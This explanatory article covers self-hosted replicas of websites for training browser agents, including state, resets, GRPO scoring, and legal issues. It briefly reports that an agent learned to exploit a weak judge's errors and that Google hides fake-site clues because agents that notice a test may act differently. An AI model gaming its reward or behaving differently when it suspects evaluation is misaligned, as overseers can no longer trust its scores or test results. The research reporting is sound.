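# Self-hosted replicas of web applications for training browser agents

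## What is a self-hosted replica, and where does a web application keep its state?

A browser agent is an AI model that operates websites as a person would, by clicking, typing, scrolling and moving between pages. At each step, it receives a description of the current page and chooses one action, until it ends the task or reaches a step limit. Developers can train such a model by trial and error, which takes thousands of attempts, and every attempt needs a website to act on.

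A self-hosted replica is a working copy or imitation of a web application that researchers run on their own machines. A live website, by contrast, is run by someone else on the public internet. A replica of a shop has a catalogue, a search box and a checkout, and it accepts orders but ships nothing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built the standard example in *WebArena*: a shop, a discussion forum, a version of the code-hosting service GitLab and a shop owner's administration site, filled mostly with data from real sites and accompanied by 812 tasks. They wanted sites that behave like real ones but stay the same from one experiment to the next.

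Keeping a replica the same is hard because a web application constantly records what its users do. Those records are its state. They are stored in more places than a user would guess, and a single click can reach most of them.

### What happens after a click on "Add to Cart"

An agent looking at a product page in the WebArena shop may see it as a screenshot, as raw HTML (the code that describes a page) or as an accessibility tree, a trimmed outline that lists each element with its role, text and an identifying number. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the "Add to Cart" button has the number 1582, and the agent's entire action is an instruction to click element 1582.

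The browser turns that click into a request to the server, using HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers share. A request carries an address, a method and sometimes data. *Client-server overview*, from the web developer reference MDN, describes several methods, including GET, which fetches something, and POST, which submits data for the server to save. The WebArena shop runs on Magento, an open-source shop program from Adobe. According to *Private content*, in Adobe's developer documentation, anything that changes the shop's data should use POST or a similar method, so adding to a cart is a POST.

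A web server receives the request and passes it to the web application, the program that contains the shop's logic. The application has to work out whose cart to change, but HTTP has no built-in link between one request and the next. Cookies provide that link. A cookie is a small piece of data that a server sends to a browser and that the browser returns with later requests to the same site.

MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* describes how a login works with cookies. The user submits a password, and if it is correct, the server replies with a cookie containing a session ID. The browser then attaches the cookie to each request, and the server checks whether the ID is still valid. The login session therefore consists of an ID in the browser and a matching record on the server. In WebArena, the researchers load a saved cookie into the browser beforehand, so the agent starts out signed in and skips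 the password form.

Once the application knows the customer, it writes to the database. Magento keeps one table for carts and another for the items in them. According to Adobe's *quote_item Table*, an item's row holds the product, the quantity, the price at that moment, the time, and the number of the item's cart. The row stays in the database after the visit, whether or not the customer pays, and Adobe recommends that shop owners periodically clear out old records, such as carts abandoned more than 60 days ago.

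To show the customer the result, the server in the textbook sequence answers the POST with a redirect, which makes the browser send a second request, a GET. The application reads the relevant data from the database, inserts it into an HTML template and returns the finished page. The browser then requests the images, style sheets and scripts that the page references.

Magento complicates the last step to make the site faster. Many shops use a cache, which keeps saved results so the server doesn't have to compute them again. A shared cache on the server can hold a product description, which is the same for every visitor, but not the contents of one customer's cart. A script in the page therefore requests the customer's private data separately and saves the reply in the browser's local storage, where later pages can read it.

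After one click, the new item is stored both as a row in the server's database and as a copy in the browser. The two can differ. If the shop changes a product's price, for instance, the browser's copy keeps the old price until the customer next changes the cart or a time limit passes (60 minutes by default).

### Browser state, server state and the clock

Local storage is only one of the places where a browser keeps data for a site:

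- Local storage holds pairs of names and values. Every tab open on the site shares it, and, as MDN's *Web Storage API* notes, it survives closing and reopening the browser.
- Session storage has the same form, but each tab has its own and loses it on closing. The HTML standard explains the purpose with a traveller who buys plane tickets in two windows at once. If the site tracked the purchase in a cookie, the choice made in one window would leak into the other, and the traveller might buy the same flight twice (WHATWG's *Web storage* is the relevant chapter).
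- IndexedDB is a proper database inside the browser, meant for larger amounts of structured data, including whole files.

The browser sends cookies to the server with each request, but it does not send the contents of these three stores, so the server cannot read them directly. The open page also keeps data in its own memory, such as a half-completed form or the variables of a running script. The browser state consists of the cookies, the three stores and the page's memory.

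The server state is everything the application keeps on the server: the database, uploaded files, login sessions, caches, the search index, and queued jobs such as an unsent confirmation email.

An application's state also depends on the time. A cookie can have an expiry date, and Magento's local copy of the cart goes stale after 60 minutes. If a researcher waited a month and then restored every file exactly, the saved login might no longer work. The term "joint state" refers to the server state, browser state and clock together.

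Researchers usually package the server's half as a container image. *What is an image?*, from the maker of Docker, the most common tool for this, defines an image as a standardized package of all the files, binaries, libraries and configuration needed to run a container. A container is an isolated process on the host machine. It can change its own data, but the image it started from cannot be modified. WebArena supplies one image per website with the site's database inside, so a user who deletes the running container and starts another gets the original shop back, without the cart row. The image contains no browser state, so this does not remove the copy of the cart in local storage.

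### From attempts to training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a program scores the attempt. Training then updates the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward, and in the simplest case it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the starting state to the end. A rollout is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from all or part of an episode.

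The reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks the final state or the agent's answer to determine whether the agent did the task. For tasks that ask a question, WebArena compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the answer must match the reference exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning as judged by a language model. For tasks that change the site, the verifier first finds the relevant content through a database query, a call to the site's own programming interface or a script run on the page, and then tests it. For example, one task asks the agent to post a question on the forum about whether a person needs a car in New York. The verifier looks up the address of the latest post, checks that it is in the New York section, opens it and looks for the required words.

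Such a verifier accepts any route to the right outcome, which is useful because most website tasks have several. But it cannot determine whether the agent produced that outcome. If an identical post from an earlier episode were still at the top of the forum, an agent that did nothing would pass.

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret on its own. Nearly every attempt at an easy task earns it, but on a hard task it may mark a rare success worth learning from. Training therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an established method, gets its baseline from a second model, typically about as large as the one being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources because its baseline is the average reward from several attempts at the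 same task. Researchers have since applied GRPO to agents, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeded, its advantage would be about +2.65. The update makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely. A clipping rule limits the incentive to move far in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting from a fixed reference version. When all eight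 rewards are equal, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the group contributes almost nothing to learning, even if all eight attempts were wrong.

Basic GRPO assigns the same advantage to every part of a rollout, so it does not identify which click mattered. The training signal comes entirely from comparing rollouts, and the comparison is fair only if they all start from the same state.

Repeated attempts at a mathematics problem all start from the same situation, because the text of the question is the entire starting situation. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, drew 64 answers to each question. A browser agent's starting situation includes both its instruction and the state of the site. Zhou and colleagues model their sites as deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. On that assumption, rollouts from one starting state can differ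 only because the model picks its actions partly at random, and training should reward or discourage those differences.

Now suppose the starting states differ within a group of four rollouts. The task is to end with exactly one kettle in the cart, but two of the four carts already contain a kettle from an earlier episode. All four agents open the product page and click "Add to Cart" once. Two pass, and the other two finish with two kettles and fail. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the same sequence of clicks gets an advantage of +1 in two rollouts and −1 in the other two. Subtracting the mean removes the effect of the starting state only when that effect is the same for every rollout in the group.

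Leftover state from other agents is worse than random differences, because it makes one agent's reward depend partly on what another agent did. Random differences would mostly act as noise, and with enough groups they might only slow training. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of this problem that occurs while agents are running, in which several agents use one shop at the same time and a product that one of them adds appears in another's cart.

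A reset returns the joint state, or part of it, to a saved starting point called the seed state, so that the next episode begins as if the last one had never happened. It must remove any trace of the earlier episode that could alter what the next agent observes, what its actions do, or how the verifier scores the result. Restoring the database alone is not enough, because a stale cart in local storage or an expired login can still change what the agent sees. An extra line in a server log can remain if the agent, the application and the verifier never read it.

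## Why train on replicas and not on live websites?

Researchers can't fully reset a live website because they don't control its server. But live websites already exist, there are far more of them than anyone could copy, and an agent that trains on them practises on the pages it will later have to use. The reasons for giving up these advantages are much stronger for some tasks than for others.

### Blocked pages and changing content

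Zhou and colleagues made WebArena independent of live sites because a live site may show an agent a CAPTCHA, and its content and configuration may change unpredictably. Each of these problems makes it unfair to compare agents tested at different times.

*WebHarbor* (2026), which rebuilt 153 websites as replicas, also ran agents on two popular sets of live-web tasks. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one set, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites. This happened even though Xue, Qi and colleagues had left out sites with strong bot protection when they compiled the set for *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025).

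How often access problems stop an agent depends heavily on how it connects. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the main evaluations in *OpenWebRL* through a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs. Their agent completed over 90% of the tasks across three live-web benchmarks, including Online-Mind2Web, in at least one of four attempts, so fewer than 10% of those tasks could have been permanently blocked. When they ran agents without the service and inspected 100 failures, 51 came from access problems such as CAPTCHAs and pages that did not load.

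Changes to live websites can make tasks outdated, and this problem is harder to solve with money. *WebHarbor* reports that website changes had made 22% of the tasks outdated in WebVoyager, a 2024 set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 set, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution.

Suppose two equally capable agents can each solve 80% of the WebVoyager tasks that still work. The one tested when the set was new would score 80%, while the one tested after 22% of the tasks had become impossible would score about 62%. Xue and colleagues plan to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. That keeps the set usable, but scores from different versions will be based partly on different tasks.

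In training, slow drift matters less than variation between visits, because the rollouts that GRPO compares can run close together in time. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebGym* that a shop's homepage may display different products on each visit, so the same actions can lead to very different outcomes.

A live site may also block only some rollouts. Suppose an agent takes the same correct steps in five rollouts, but in two of them the site shows a CAPTCHA that it cannot pass. The update then discourages those steps in the two blocked rollouts and encourages them in the other three.

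### Actions that an outsider cannot undo

Training by trial and error requires many attempts from the same starting point. If the task is to order a kettle, five successful rollouts on a live shop produce five real orders. The researcher can discard each agent's browser, with its cookies and local storage, but the orders remain in the shop's database.

Cancelling an order doesn't restore the starting state either, because the cancelled order stays in the account's history, where the next agent may see it. An agent may be able to delete a forum post, but people may already have read or answered it. If an agent deletes a repository from a code-hosting site, only the company that runs the site can say whether a copy survives. In each case, the next episode starts from a different state or depends on someone else's help.

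Mistakes on a live website can also harm people who have nothing to do with the experiment. One WebArena task asks the agent to delete the reviews from a scammer named Yoke. An agent that misreads the list could delete honest customers' reviews instead. The reward would be 0 either way, but the researcher could restore the reviews only on a replica.

Reinforcement learning makes such errors likely, because the model has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 rollouts. At that scale, an error rate of one unwanted purchase per hundred rollouts would produce 540 unwanted purchases. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) give interference with other users as one reason to train on copies.

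The site's owner could remove this problem by offering a test account or a private copy, though a private copy would itself be a kind of replica. Better CAPTCHA solving or faster browsers would not remove it.

### Logins, rate limits and terms of use

In *CUA-GYM*, a collection of training tasks for agents that operate computers, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a program cannot set a real website to a chosen state, inspect that state or reset it. They attribute this to authentication, rate limits and state that nobody can reproduce.

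Many everyday tasks require a login. On a live site, agents working in parallel would each need an account, or they would share one and see each other's changes. Opening hundreds of accounts for programs is questionable, and Yang and colleagues list the mass creation of inauthentic accounts as a possible misuse of web agents. On a replica, the researcher can create as many accounts as the experiment needs.

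Training on live websites reaches rate limits, which cap how many requests a site accepts from one source in a given time, sooner than ordinary browsing does. The rollout system that Bai and colleagues built can collect 1,800 rollouts, averaging 13.2 steps each, in half an hour, or about 13 browser steps per second. About half of their tasks use the 20 most common websites, so those sites receive much of the load. They observed that some sites block frequent requests from the same server and that the block rate rose during training.

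Many sites also restrict automated use in their terms. Chae and colleagues warn that agents exploring live sites may violate platform policies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training on live sites places load on other people's servers, and they limited the rate of their own requests. Training on replicas avoids the automated visits and the load, but *WebHarbor* notes that third parties may hold rights to the designs, trademarks and images that a replica reproduces.

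### Read-only and state-changing tasks

In a read-only task, the agent has to find something and leaves the site's data essentially unchanged. In a state-changing task, it has to make a lasting change, such as a purchase, a post or a new account setting. Zhou and colleagues divide their tasks slightly differently, into information seeking ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"), site navigation, and operations on content or configuration. The first two are mostly read-only.

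Agents can train on live websites for read-only tasks, because nothing needs undoing and agents that visit at about the same time see roughly the same server state. Sites still block agents and change their pages, which makes some tasks unusable and adds noise, but researchers can discard some of the damaged data. Tasks that change a site's state have the same problems, and each attempt can also spoil the starting point for the next, so the case for replicas is strongest for these tasks.

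The two categories are not sharply separated. Yang and colleagues show their agent adding a pair of brown clogs to a cart on a live shop, which changes the server's data. But a shop typically ties the cart of a visitor without an account to a cookie, so a fresh browser starts with an empty cart, even if the old one stays in the database. This change is tolerable because it is confined to a session the researcher can discard, whereas paying for the clogs would not be. Answering the question about shampoo changes no data, but it requires a login and a purchase history.

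Live-web task sets consist mostly of reading tasks. *WebHarbor* compared three agents on Online-Mind2Web, and of the 139 tasks that ran validly for all three, 128 were information retrieval. In its own collection of 3,518 replica tasks, 35.6% change persistent state and 31.8% require authentication. Language models classified the tasks in both sets, so the shares are approximate, but the difference is large.

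Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, used a language model to label the interactions in 15,700 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including WebArena. Searching, filtering and extracting information dominated, and no task received a label for uploading a file. Benchmark designers seem to favour reading tasks even when they control the server, so the difficulty of using live sites is probably not the only reason these tasks dominate.

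### How agents train on live websites

Researchers have nonetheless trained agents on live websites. Bai and colleagues started from ten existing task sets and assembled 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model, and its success rate on websites it had not trained on rose from 26.2% to 42.9%.

The variety of the training tasks contributed to that gain. In a separate comparison, removing half of their subject areas lowered the best success rate from 34.5% to 31.0%. No collection of replicas is nearly this broad. *WebHarbor*, one of the larger collections, has 153 sites.

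Yang and colleagues narrowed the same pool to about 2,200 tasks by removing near-duplicates and tasks on obscure or unstable websites. *WebHarbor* reports that the final training set covered 704 live sites. The model first learned from 412 successful demonstrations by a larger model, so it could already use a browser reasonably well when reinforcement learning began.

Each training rollout ran in an isolated sandbox with its own browser, which kept stale cookies and crashes from affecting other rollouts. This resets the browser's state but not the server's, which is usually enough for a read-only task without a login.

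The rest of the procedure deals with an unreliable web:

- The software retries the first page load several times and sets time limits on later steps.
- It records why each rollout ended, to separate the model's mistakes from network failures and blocks.
- It can add unreachable or hostile sites to a blacklist, so that later training avoids them. Bai and colleagues keep a similar list, with a language model detecting the blocks.
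- It can exclude a rollout from the update when the infrastructure or the scoring failed.
- It discards any group in which all rewards are equal, which removes tasks where every attempt met the same block.

The last of these filters would not remove the group from the earlier example, in which a CAPTCHA stopped only two of five agents, because its rewards differ. The group stays in training unless the software identifies the two blocked rollouts as environment failures.

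In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) save a real site's HTTP responses and replay them during training, so that the agent sees stable pages even if the live site changes. This is a compromise between training on the live site and building a replica.

Live training also needs a different verifier, because researchers cannot query a live shop's database. A language model has to judge success from what the agent saw and did. In *OpenWebRL*, the judge receives the task, the final answer, the action history and three recent screenshots. Bai and colleagues give their judge a list of criteria for each task and reward a rollout only if it meets all of them.

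This suits questions whose answers are visible on a page, but it depends heavily on the quality of the judge. When Yang and colleagues tried a weaker judge, the agent learned to exploit its errors, so training rewards rose while success in evaluation was substantially lower. With a strong judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a typical run needed 43,200 calls and cost about $545. They then trained a smaller judge that gave nearly the same final results.

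Replicas make it possible to check the database directly, but they don't guarantee a good verifier. In a small human evaluation of the replicas that Chae and colleagues generated, the automatic checks were correct for only 76% of the tasks. The *WebHarbor* team had full access to its own databases, but for training it used the same GPT-4.1 judge as *OpenWebRL* to keep the comparison between the two fair.

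The main drawback of live training is that it leaves out many sites and tasks. Blacklists and filters steer practice towards sites that tolerate automated visitors, and the rising block rate in *WebGym* suggests that the number of such sites can fall during a run. Tasks that require a login are mostly missing too. None of the safeguards can reverse a payment, a message or a deletion, so the agent gets little or no practice at the tasks where a mistake would harm its user most.

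## How are replicas built, and what does each method preserve?

Anyone can save a website's pages, images and scripts, because the browser receives everything a visitor sees. The program that produces those pages and the database behind it stay on the owner's servers, so a replica needs a substitute for them. Researchers mostly run a different program that does the same job, write a new program that imitates the site, or record the real server's responses and play them back.

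### Open-source software filled with real data

WebArena uses the first method. To decide which kinds of site to include, Zhou and colleagues reviewed about 200 examples from their own browser histories and picked the four most prominent categories. For each category, they chose an open-source program of a kind that real sites use. Magento runs both the shop and the shop owner's administration site. Postmill, a forum program, stands in for Reddit. GitLab's code is public, so WebArena runs GitLab itself.

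The sites were then filled with samples of real data. The shop has about 90,000 products, the forum has 95 sections with 127,390 posts, and the GitLab site has 300 repositories. The repositories include popular projects with many open issues as well as small personal ones, as on a real code-hosting site.

The team had to create account histories separately because an outsider cannot download a customer's past orders. They set up one user per site, including a shopper with more than 35 orders over two years and a GitLab user who maintains several popular projects. An agent needs this history to answer questions such as when the shopper last bought shampoo.

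This method preserves server logic better than the other two. Magento is built to run real shops, so its wish lists, product comparisons and order records work even if the researchers' tasks don't call for them. This matters in trial-and-error training because agents often leave the expected route.

A replica built from an open-source program does not reproduce a particular site. An agent in the WebArena shop sees neither Amazon's layout nor its search results. GitLab is an exception, because the replica and the live website run essentially the same software. The method also requires a suitable open-source program, and a full commercial program takes more resources to run than a small imitation. *WebHarbor* describes such replicas as resource-intensive to deploy and reset.

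### Imitations of named sites

To reproduce the look and workflow of a particular site, builders have to write a new program. Garg and colleagues did this for 11 well-known sites in REAL, a 2025 benchmark. Its replicas keep the changes an agent makes, but the agent starts out signed in and never has to log in.

Coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct programs, have since made imitations much cheaper. Chae and colleagues used one to copy 149 sites in a system called VeriEnv. The agent receives screenshots of the real site and produces three things:

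- the application's code
- a database with its contents
- a query interface in the programming language Python, through which other programs can read the site's state.

It also writes scripts to start and reset the site, then opens the site in a browser to find and fix functions that fail. Building a site and generating its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average, so all 149 sites would cost about $540.

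The query interface makes automatic scoring possible. For example, on a copy of an apartment-listing site, one of the agent's tasks is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the first one. A short program fetches the same sorted list through the query interface and takes the first entry. This confirms that the task has an answer and provides the verifier's reference answer.

But the coding agent wrote both the site and the interface. If the sorting contained a bug, the page and the reference answer could be wrong in the same way, and an agent that repeated the error would still earn its reward. Resets can also make a reference answer wrong. Some reset scripts fill the database with random data without fixing the random seed, so the data differs after each reset. Chae and colleagues found that this was the most common cause of wrong scores, and that they could reliably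 correct it by rerunning the checking programs.

Wang and colleagues used several agents to build the 94 mock web applications in CUA-Gym. They chose many of the applications using data on what people do at work and which software they use. A planning agent studies the real application through web research and screenshots, then writes a specification of its features, data and layout. A second agent writes the code. A third tries every interactive element and reports differences from the specification. The second and third agents repeat their steps until the mock application matches the specification.

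Each mock is a single-page application, which loads once and then redraws itself with scripts. All 94 have the same programming interface, which lets researchers read, replace or reset a session's state. The mail application, for example, can start with an empty inbox, messages about an approaching deadline or a large backlog, without changes to its code. A verifier can compare the state before and after an episode to find exactly what changed.

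This gives researchers a lot of control, but the mocks are less complete copies. In *WebHarbor*'s comparison, the CUA-Gym applications used generated images or had only partial image coverage, and agents could not practise logging in through the page.

### Deciding how much of a site to copy

Nobody can rebuild Amazon's whole catalogue, so every replica covers only part of the original site. *WebHarbor* chooses which part by copying whatever the site's tasks require. Each task specifies the pages where the agent starts and finishes, the items and details it needs to see, the actions it must take and the lasting changes that should result.

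A coding agent first explores the live website and notes its pages, links, controls and appearance. It then writes an application that stores its data in SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file. The images come from the original site or from similar public sources.

Next, the coding agent attempts each task on the copy until it reaches something the copy cannot do. If a page is missing, the agent adds it. If a form does nothing when submitted, the agent writes server code to process it. If there is too little to choose from, the agent adds records to the database. It then resets the site and runs the whole task again.

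Copying only what a task needs would make the task too easy. If the agent has to find a particular kettle and the shop sells only one, any search will succeed. The team therefore includes plausible alternatives and items that almost meet the requirements.

Human reviewers check the results because coding agents tend to miss certain defects in their own sites. In a pilot study of 26 sites, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. The reviewers compare each replica with its original, carry out every task and send defects back to the coding agent. A site goes through two or three rounds on average, and each round takes one to two hours. For 153 sites, that is roughly 300 to 900 hours of review. The whole project took 57 contributors about five months.

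A replica that includes only the functions its tasks need works well as long as agents stay roughly within those tasks. Other functions may be missing even though the page appears to offer them, so an agent in training could learn to avoid a button that works on the live website.

### Rebuilding a site from its address

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to match the accuracy of a reviewed copy without the human labour. The system starts from a site's address and had produced 244 replicas by October 2026. After the initial setup and any necessary authorisation, it needs no manual programming or repair for individual sites. Recorded model fees averaged $2.63 per site across the 84 sites with cost records, but this excludes some calls and other overheads.

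WebAnything builds an imitation of a website, though it starts by recording the live one. An agent browses the site and saves the structure and appearance of each page, the files it uses, and what the page looked like before and after each action. It treats the same menu open and closed as separate states, even though the page's address has not changed. The agent then writes a new program that has to reproduce these observations, rather than playing them back.

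A separate inspecting agent then tests a frozen version of the replica. It can compare the replica with the evidence but cannot edit the code. The building agent repairs any differences. If the evidence does not show how the original behaves, the building agent returns to the live website to collect more. In a copy of the design tool Figma, for example, the inspecting agent found that the comment box was in the wrong place and looked wrong. The saved evidence was enough to correct it.

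Xie and colleagues looked at 229 pairs of reports, each with one from the building agent and one from the inspecting agent. The building agent's checks had passed in 219 pairs. The inspecting agent found differences from the original in 39. This suggests that separate inspection is useful, but it is weak evidence for how often a builder misses its own mistakes, because only one of the 39 pairs had both reports strictly matched to the same version of a replica.

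On five sites that both projects had copied, Xie and colleagues found that WebAnything's pages looked closer to the originals, but *WebHarbor*'s passed more functional tests. A page can look right without working, because its behaviour only shows when someone uses it.

Some site behaviour is especially hard to observe because it appears only after an action with real consequences, such as paying for a flight or deleting an account. A builder who avoids these actions has to infer the result from documentation or similar sites. Builders therefore probably have the least evidence about the actions where mistakes do the most harm.

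### Recorded traffic and changing tokens

The third method saves a live website's responses and replays them, so it does not need a substitute program. The idea goes back at least to World of Bits, a 2017 benchmark that used recorded pages for simple tasks. Kar and colleagues extended it to thousands of sites in a collection called Weblica-Cache.

The main difficulty is recognising a request when it comes again. Many requests contain a timestamp, a session token or some other value that changes on every visit. Suppose the browser sent this request during the recording:

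`/search?q=kettle&time=1001&token=a7f`

During training, the same search might produce this one:

`/search?q=kettle&time=2002&token=c31`

An exact comparison finds no match, so the results do not appear. The replay software has to ignore the time and token but keep the search term. Both requests then reduce to `/search?q=kettle`, which the software uses as the key to look up the saved response. A request's headers or POST data can also contain changing values.

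Each site uses different names for these values, and writing the rules by hand for thousands of sites would take too long. Kar and colleagues automated the work:

1. An agent carries out a task on the live website while the software records all the traffic.
2. The software replays the session and lists the requests for which it finds no saved response.
3. It compares each of these with similar requests in the recording to find the values that changed.
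4. The system creates rules that remove those values for that site. It also creates stand-in responses for requests that the page can do without, such as those that collect visitor statistics.
5. An agent attempts the task again with no network connection. The researchers keep the recording only if the agent succeeds.

Requests go unmatched if a rule removes too little, and different requests get the same key if it removes too much. For instance, if a rule dropped the page number from a search, the agent might click through to the second page of results and see the first page again. The final test catches such errors only if they affect the route the agent takes.

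The researchers began with a pool of tasks on 146,000 websites and kept 15,600 recorded environments. The agent sees the real site's design and content as they were on the day of the recording. The site's scripts still run in the browser, so menus open and forms accept text. The agent cannot alter the saved responses, so a fresh browser is usually enough to reset the environment.

### Why a recording cannot process a new order

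A working server takes a request, r, and combines it with its current state, s. It produces a response, y, and a new state, s′:

$$(y, s') = f(r, s)$$

The function f is the application's logic. A recording contains neither f nor s. It contains a list, R, of saved responses, and the replay software looks up the request in that list after a rule, k, has removed the changing values:

$$y = R(k(r))$$

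If an agent orders two kettles for delivery to an address that isn't in the recording, its POST request contains a new combination of product, quantity and address. The replay software either finds no match or returns the closest saved response, which might confirm a different order. No program checks the stock, calculates the total or adds a row to a database.

Even if the agent places exactly the same order as in the recording, a replica that looks up saved responses by request alone will show the same order history before and after, because the request for that page is identical both times. A more elaborate system could save both versions of the page and return them in sequence, but this would work only if the agent followed the recorded steps in order.

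Replay is still useful because most of an agent's steps don't change the server's data. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 1,800 successful rollouts on websites that a language model had invented. Most steps were navigating, inspecting, scrolling or entering text, and only a few wrote to the site's stored data. The proportions may differ on real sites, but the same pattern is plausible for ordinary browsing.

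Steps that write data are few but important. In a 20-step purchase, a recording might respond correctly to 19 steps but fail when the agent places the order, which decides the reward. Steps that only read data can also fail if the agent searches for something that nobody searched for during the recording.

Kar and colleagues therefore had a coding agent write about 2,800 additional sites, partly to cover tasks that change a site's state. The sites are invented, span many categories and visual styles, and have no server program or database. When a browser agent adds an item to a cart, a script saves it in the browser's local storage, so it can't be seen from another browser.

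### The three methods compared

The entries for imitations describe the typical case, since the projects differ a good deal.

| | Open-source software with real data | Imitation of a named site | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | WebArena | REAL, VeriEnv, CUA-Gym, *WebHarbor*, WebAnything | Weblica-Cache |
| Looks | The software's own design | Close to the named site, with varying accuracy | The real pages on the day of recording |
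| Content | Large samples of real data | A selection of real or generated data | Only what the recording captured |
| Server logic | That of a complete working product | Only the functions that the builder wrote | None |
| Login | Works, though agents start signed in | Works on some replicas, missing or already done on others | No new login, only saved responses |
| Lasting changes | Yes | Yes, within the functions provided | None on the server |
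| Reset | Start a new container from the image | Restore the database or call a reset function | Start a fresh browser |

Tasks such as a purchase or a deletion need either open-source software or an imitation. Open-source software has deeper and better-tested logic, but an imitation can reproduce a particular site when no public program exists for it. Recordings suit tasks that mostly involve reading, and they can cover many more sites.

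### Imitation sites under real addresses

A replica normally has its own address, which agents can often see. WebArena and Weblica both include the page's address in what the agent observes. An agent that expects to be on a well-known site could therefore notice that it is on a different one.

Google's Mirror Dimension, a sealed imitation of the internet for training and testing agents, removes clues that a site is fake, such as buttons that do not work. According to Europa Press' *Google crea un internet aislado y realista para evaluar y entrenar* (2026), Google does this because an agent that notices a fake site may suspect a test and behave differently.

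The agent uses Chrome without a visible window. The browser runs inside gVisor, a tool that isolates containers from the host machine, and has no route to the public internet. When the agent tries to open YouTube, the system intercepts the request and sends it to a local server with an imitation of the site, but the browser still shows YouTube's real address.

Chrome would normally reject a secure connection to an imitation of YouTube at YouTube's address, because the imitation has no valid certificate. A certificate is a digital document that links a server to its address and is signed by an authority that Chrome trusts. Google therefore created its own certificate authority and installed it in the isolated browser beforehand. When the agent visits a site, a proxy, which is a program that sits between the browser and the local server, creates a certificate for that site, and Chrome treats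 the connection as genuine.

Three AI agents build the sites. The first decides which functions a site needs, such as filters or a shopping cart that keeps its contents, and creates basic images. The second writes the code. The third looks for script errors, layouts that break on some screen sizes and accessibility problems. CUA-Gym divides the work in a similar way and also produces imitations. The journalist Монахова reports in *Google создала «копию интернета» для обучения ИИ-агентов* that there are thousands of sites.

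The system for diverting requests does not depend on how the sites were made, so in principle researchers could use it with a WebArena shop or a set of recordings. Because browsers store cookies and local storage by site address, it would also let a replica store this data under the live site's address. But it cannot supply missing functions, and an agent that knows YouTube well might still notice that the imitation is shallow.

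According to Europa Press, Google can run thousands of security tests a day in this environment.

### Copyright and trademarks

In the summer of 2025, lawyers at United Airlines found an almost perfect copy of the company's website, including its name and logo, and sent a takedown notice alleging copyright infringement. AGI, the start-up behind REAL, had built the copy. Its founder, Div Garg, renamed the site "Fly Unified" and removed the logo, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. AGI has also built versions of Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail, called Omnizon, Staynb and Go Mail.

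Garg told the newspaper he was not worried about further legal action now that the names and logos were gone. John Qian, whose start-up Matrices also builds replicas, largely agreed but said the law was not completely settled. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, said training AI on such copies could violate copyright, although courts might eventually decide that the law permits it.

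Names and logos fall mainly under trademark law, but copyright can protect a site's text, images and other original material, so renaming a replica solves only part of the legal problem. In a WebArena-style replica, an open-source licence covers the program but not necessarily the product descriptions and posts that researchers import into it. An imitation may reproduce protected designs or images, and a recording contains the original site's files.

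The legal risk may also depend on how researchers use a replica. Most of this work takes place in private, but The Star notes that some start-ups have put their copies on the public internet to advertise them to AI companies, where the owners of the original sites can find them. Removing the brand reduces one legal risk but makes the replica less faithful. For example, an agent told to book a flight on United has to use a site called Fly Unified.

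## How is the server put back to its starting state, and at what cost?

Before each episode, the researcher has to undo the last agent's changes to the server. The simplest way is to delete the running copy of the site and start a fresh one. This restores nearly everything, but a large application is slow to start, and a training run may need tens of thousands of starts. Faster methods either restore only part of the server state or depend on special storage.

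### Replacing the whole container

WebArena resets a site by stopping and deleting its container, then starting a new one. This undoes every change because the containers keep no files elsewhere on the host machine. Zhou and colleagues say the process takes between a few seconds and one minute, depending on the site.

They considered this delay small for testing because many tasks only read data and don't require a reset, and an evaluation already spends a lot of time waiting for the language model. Even if all 812 tasks needed a one-minute reset, a full pass through the benchmark would take only about 13.5 hours longer. That may be tolerable for a test that runs once per model, but training can need that many resets for every two updates.

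According to *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), WebArena's official advice is to reset the sites after each run of the whole benchmark, so later tasks can start from a site that earlier tasks have changed.

A new container also needs configuration before an agent can use it. A Magento shop stores its own web address in its database and uses it to build the links on its pages. The right address depends on the machine that runs the shop, so the one in the image is often wrong, and every reset restores that wrong address. In the original setup, the researcher corrects the address by running commands inside the container.

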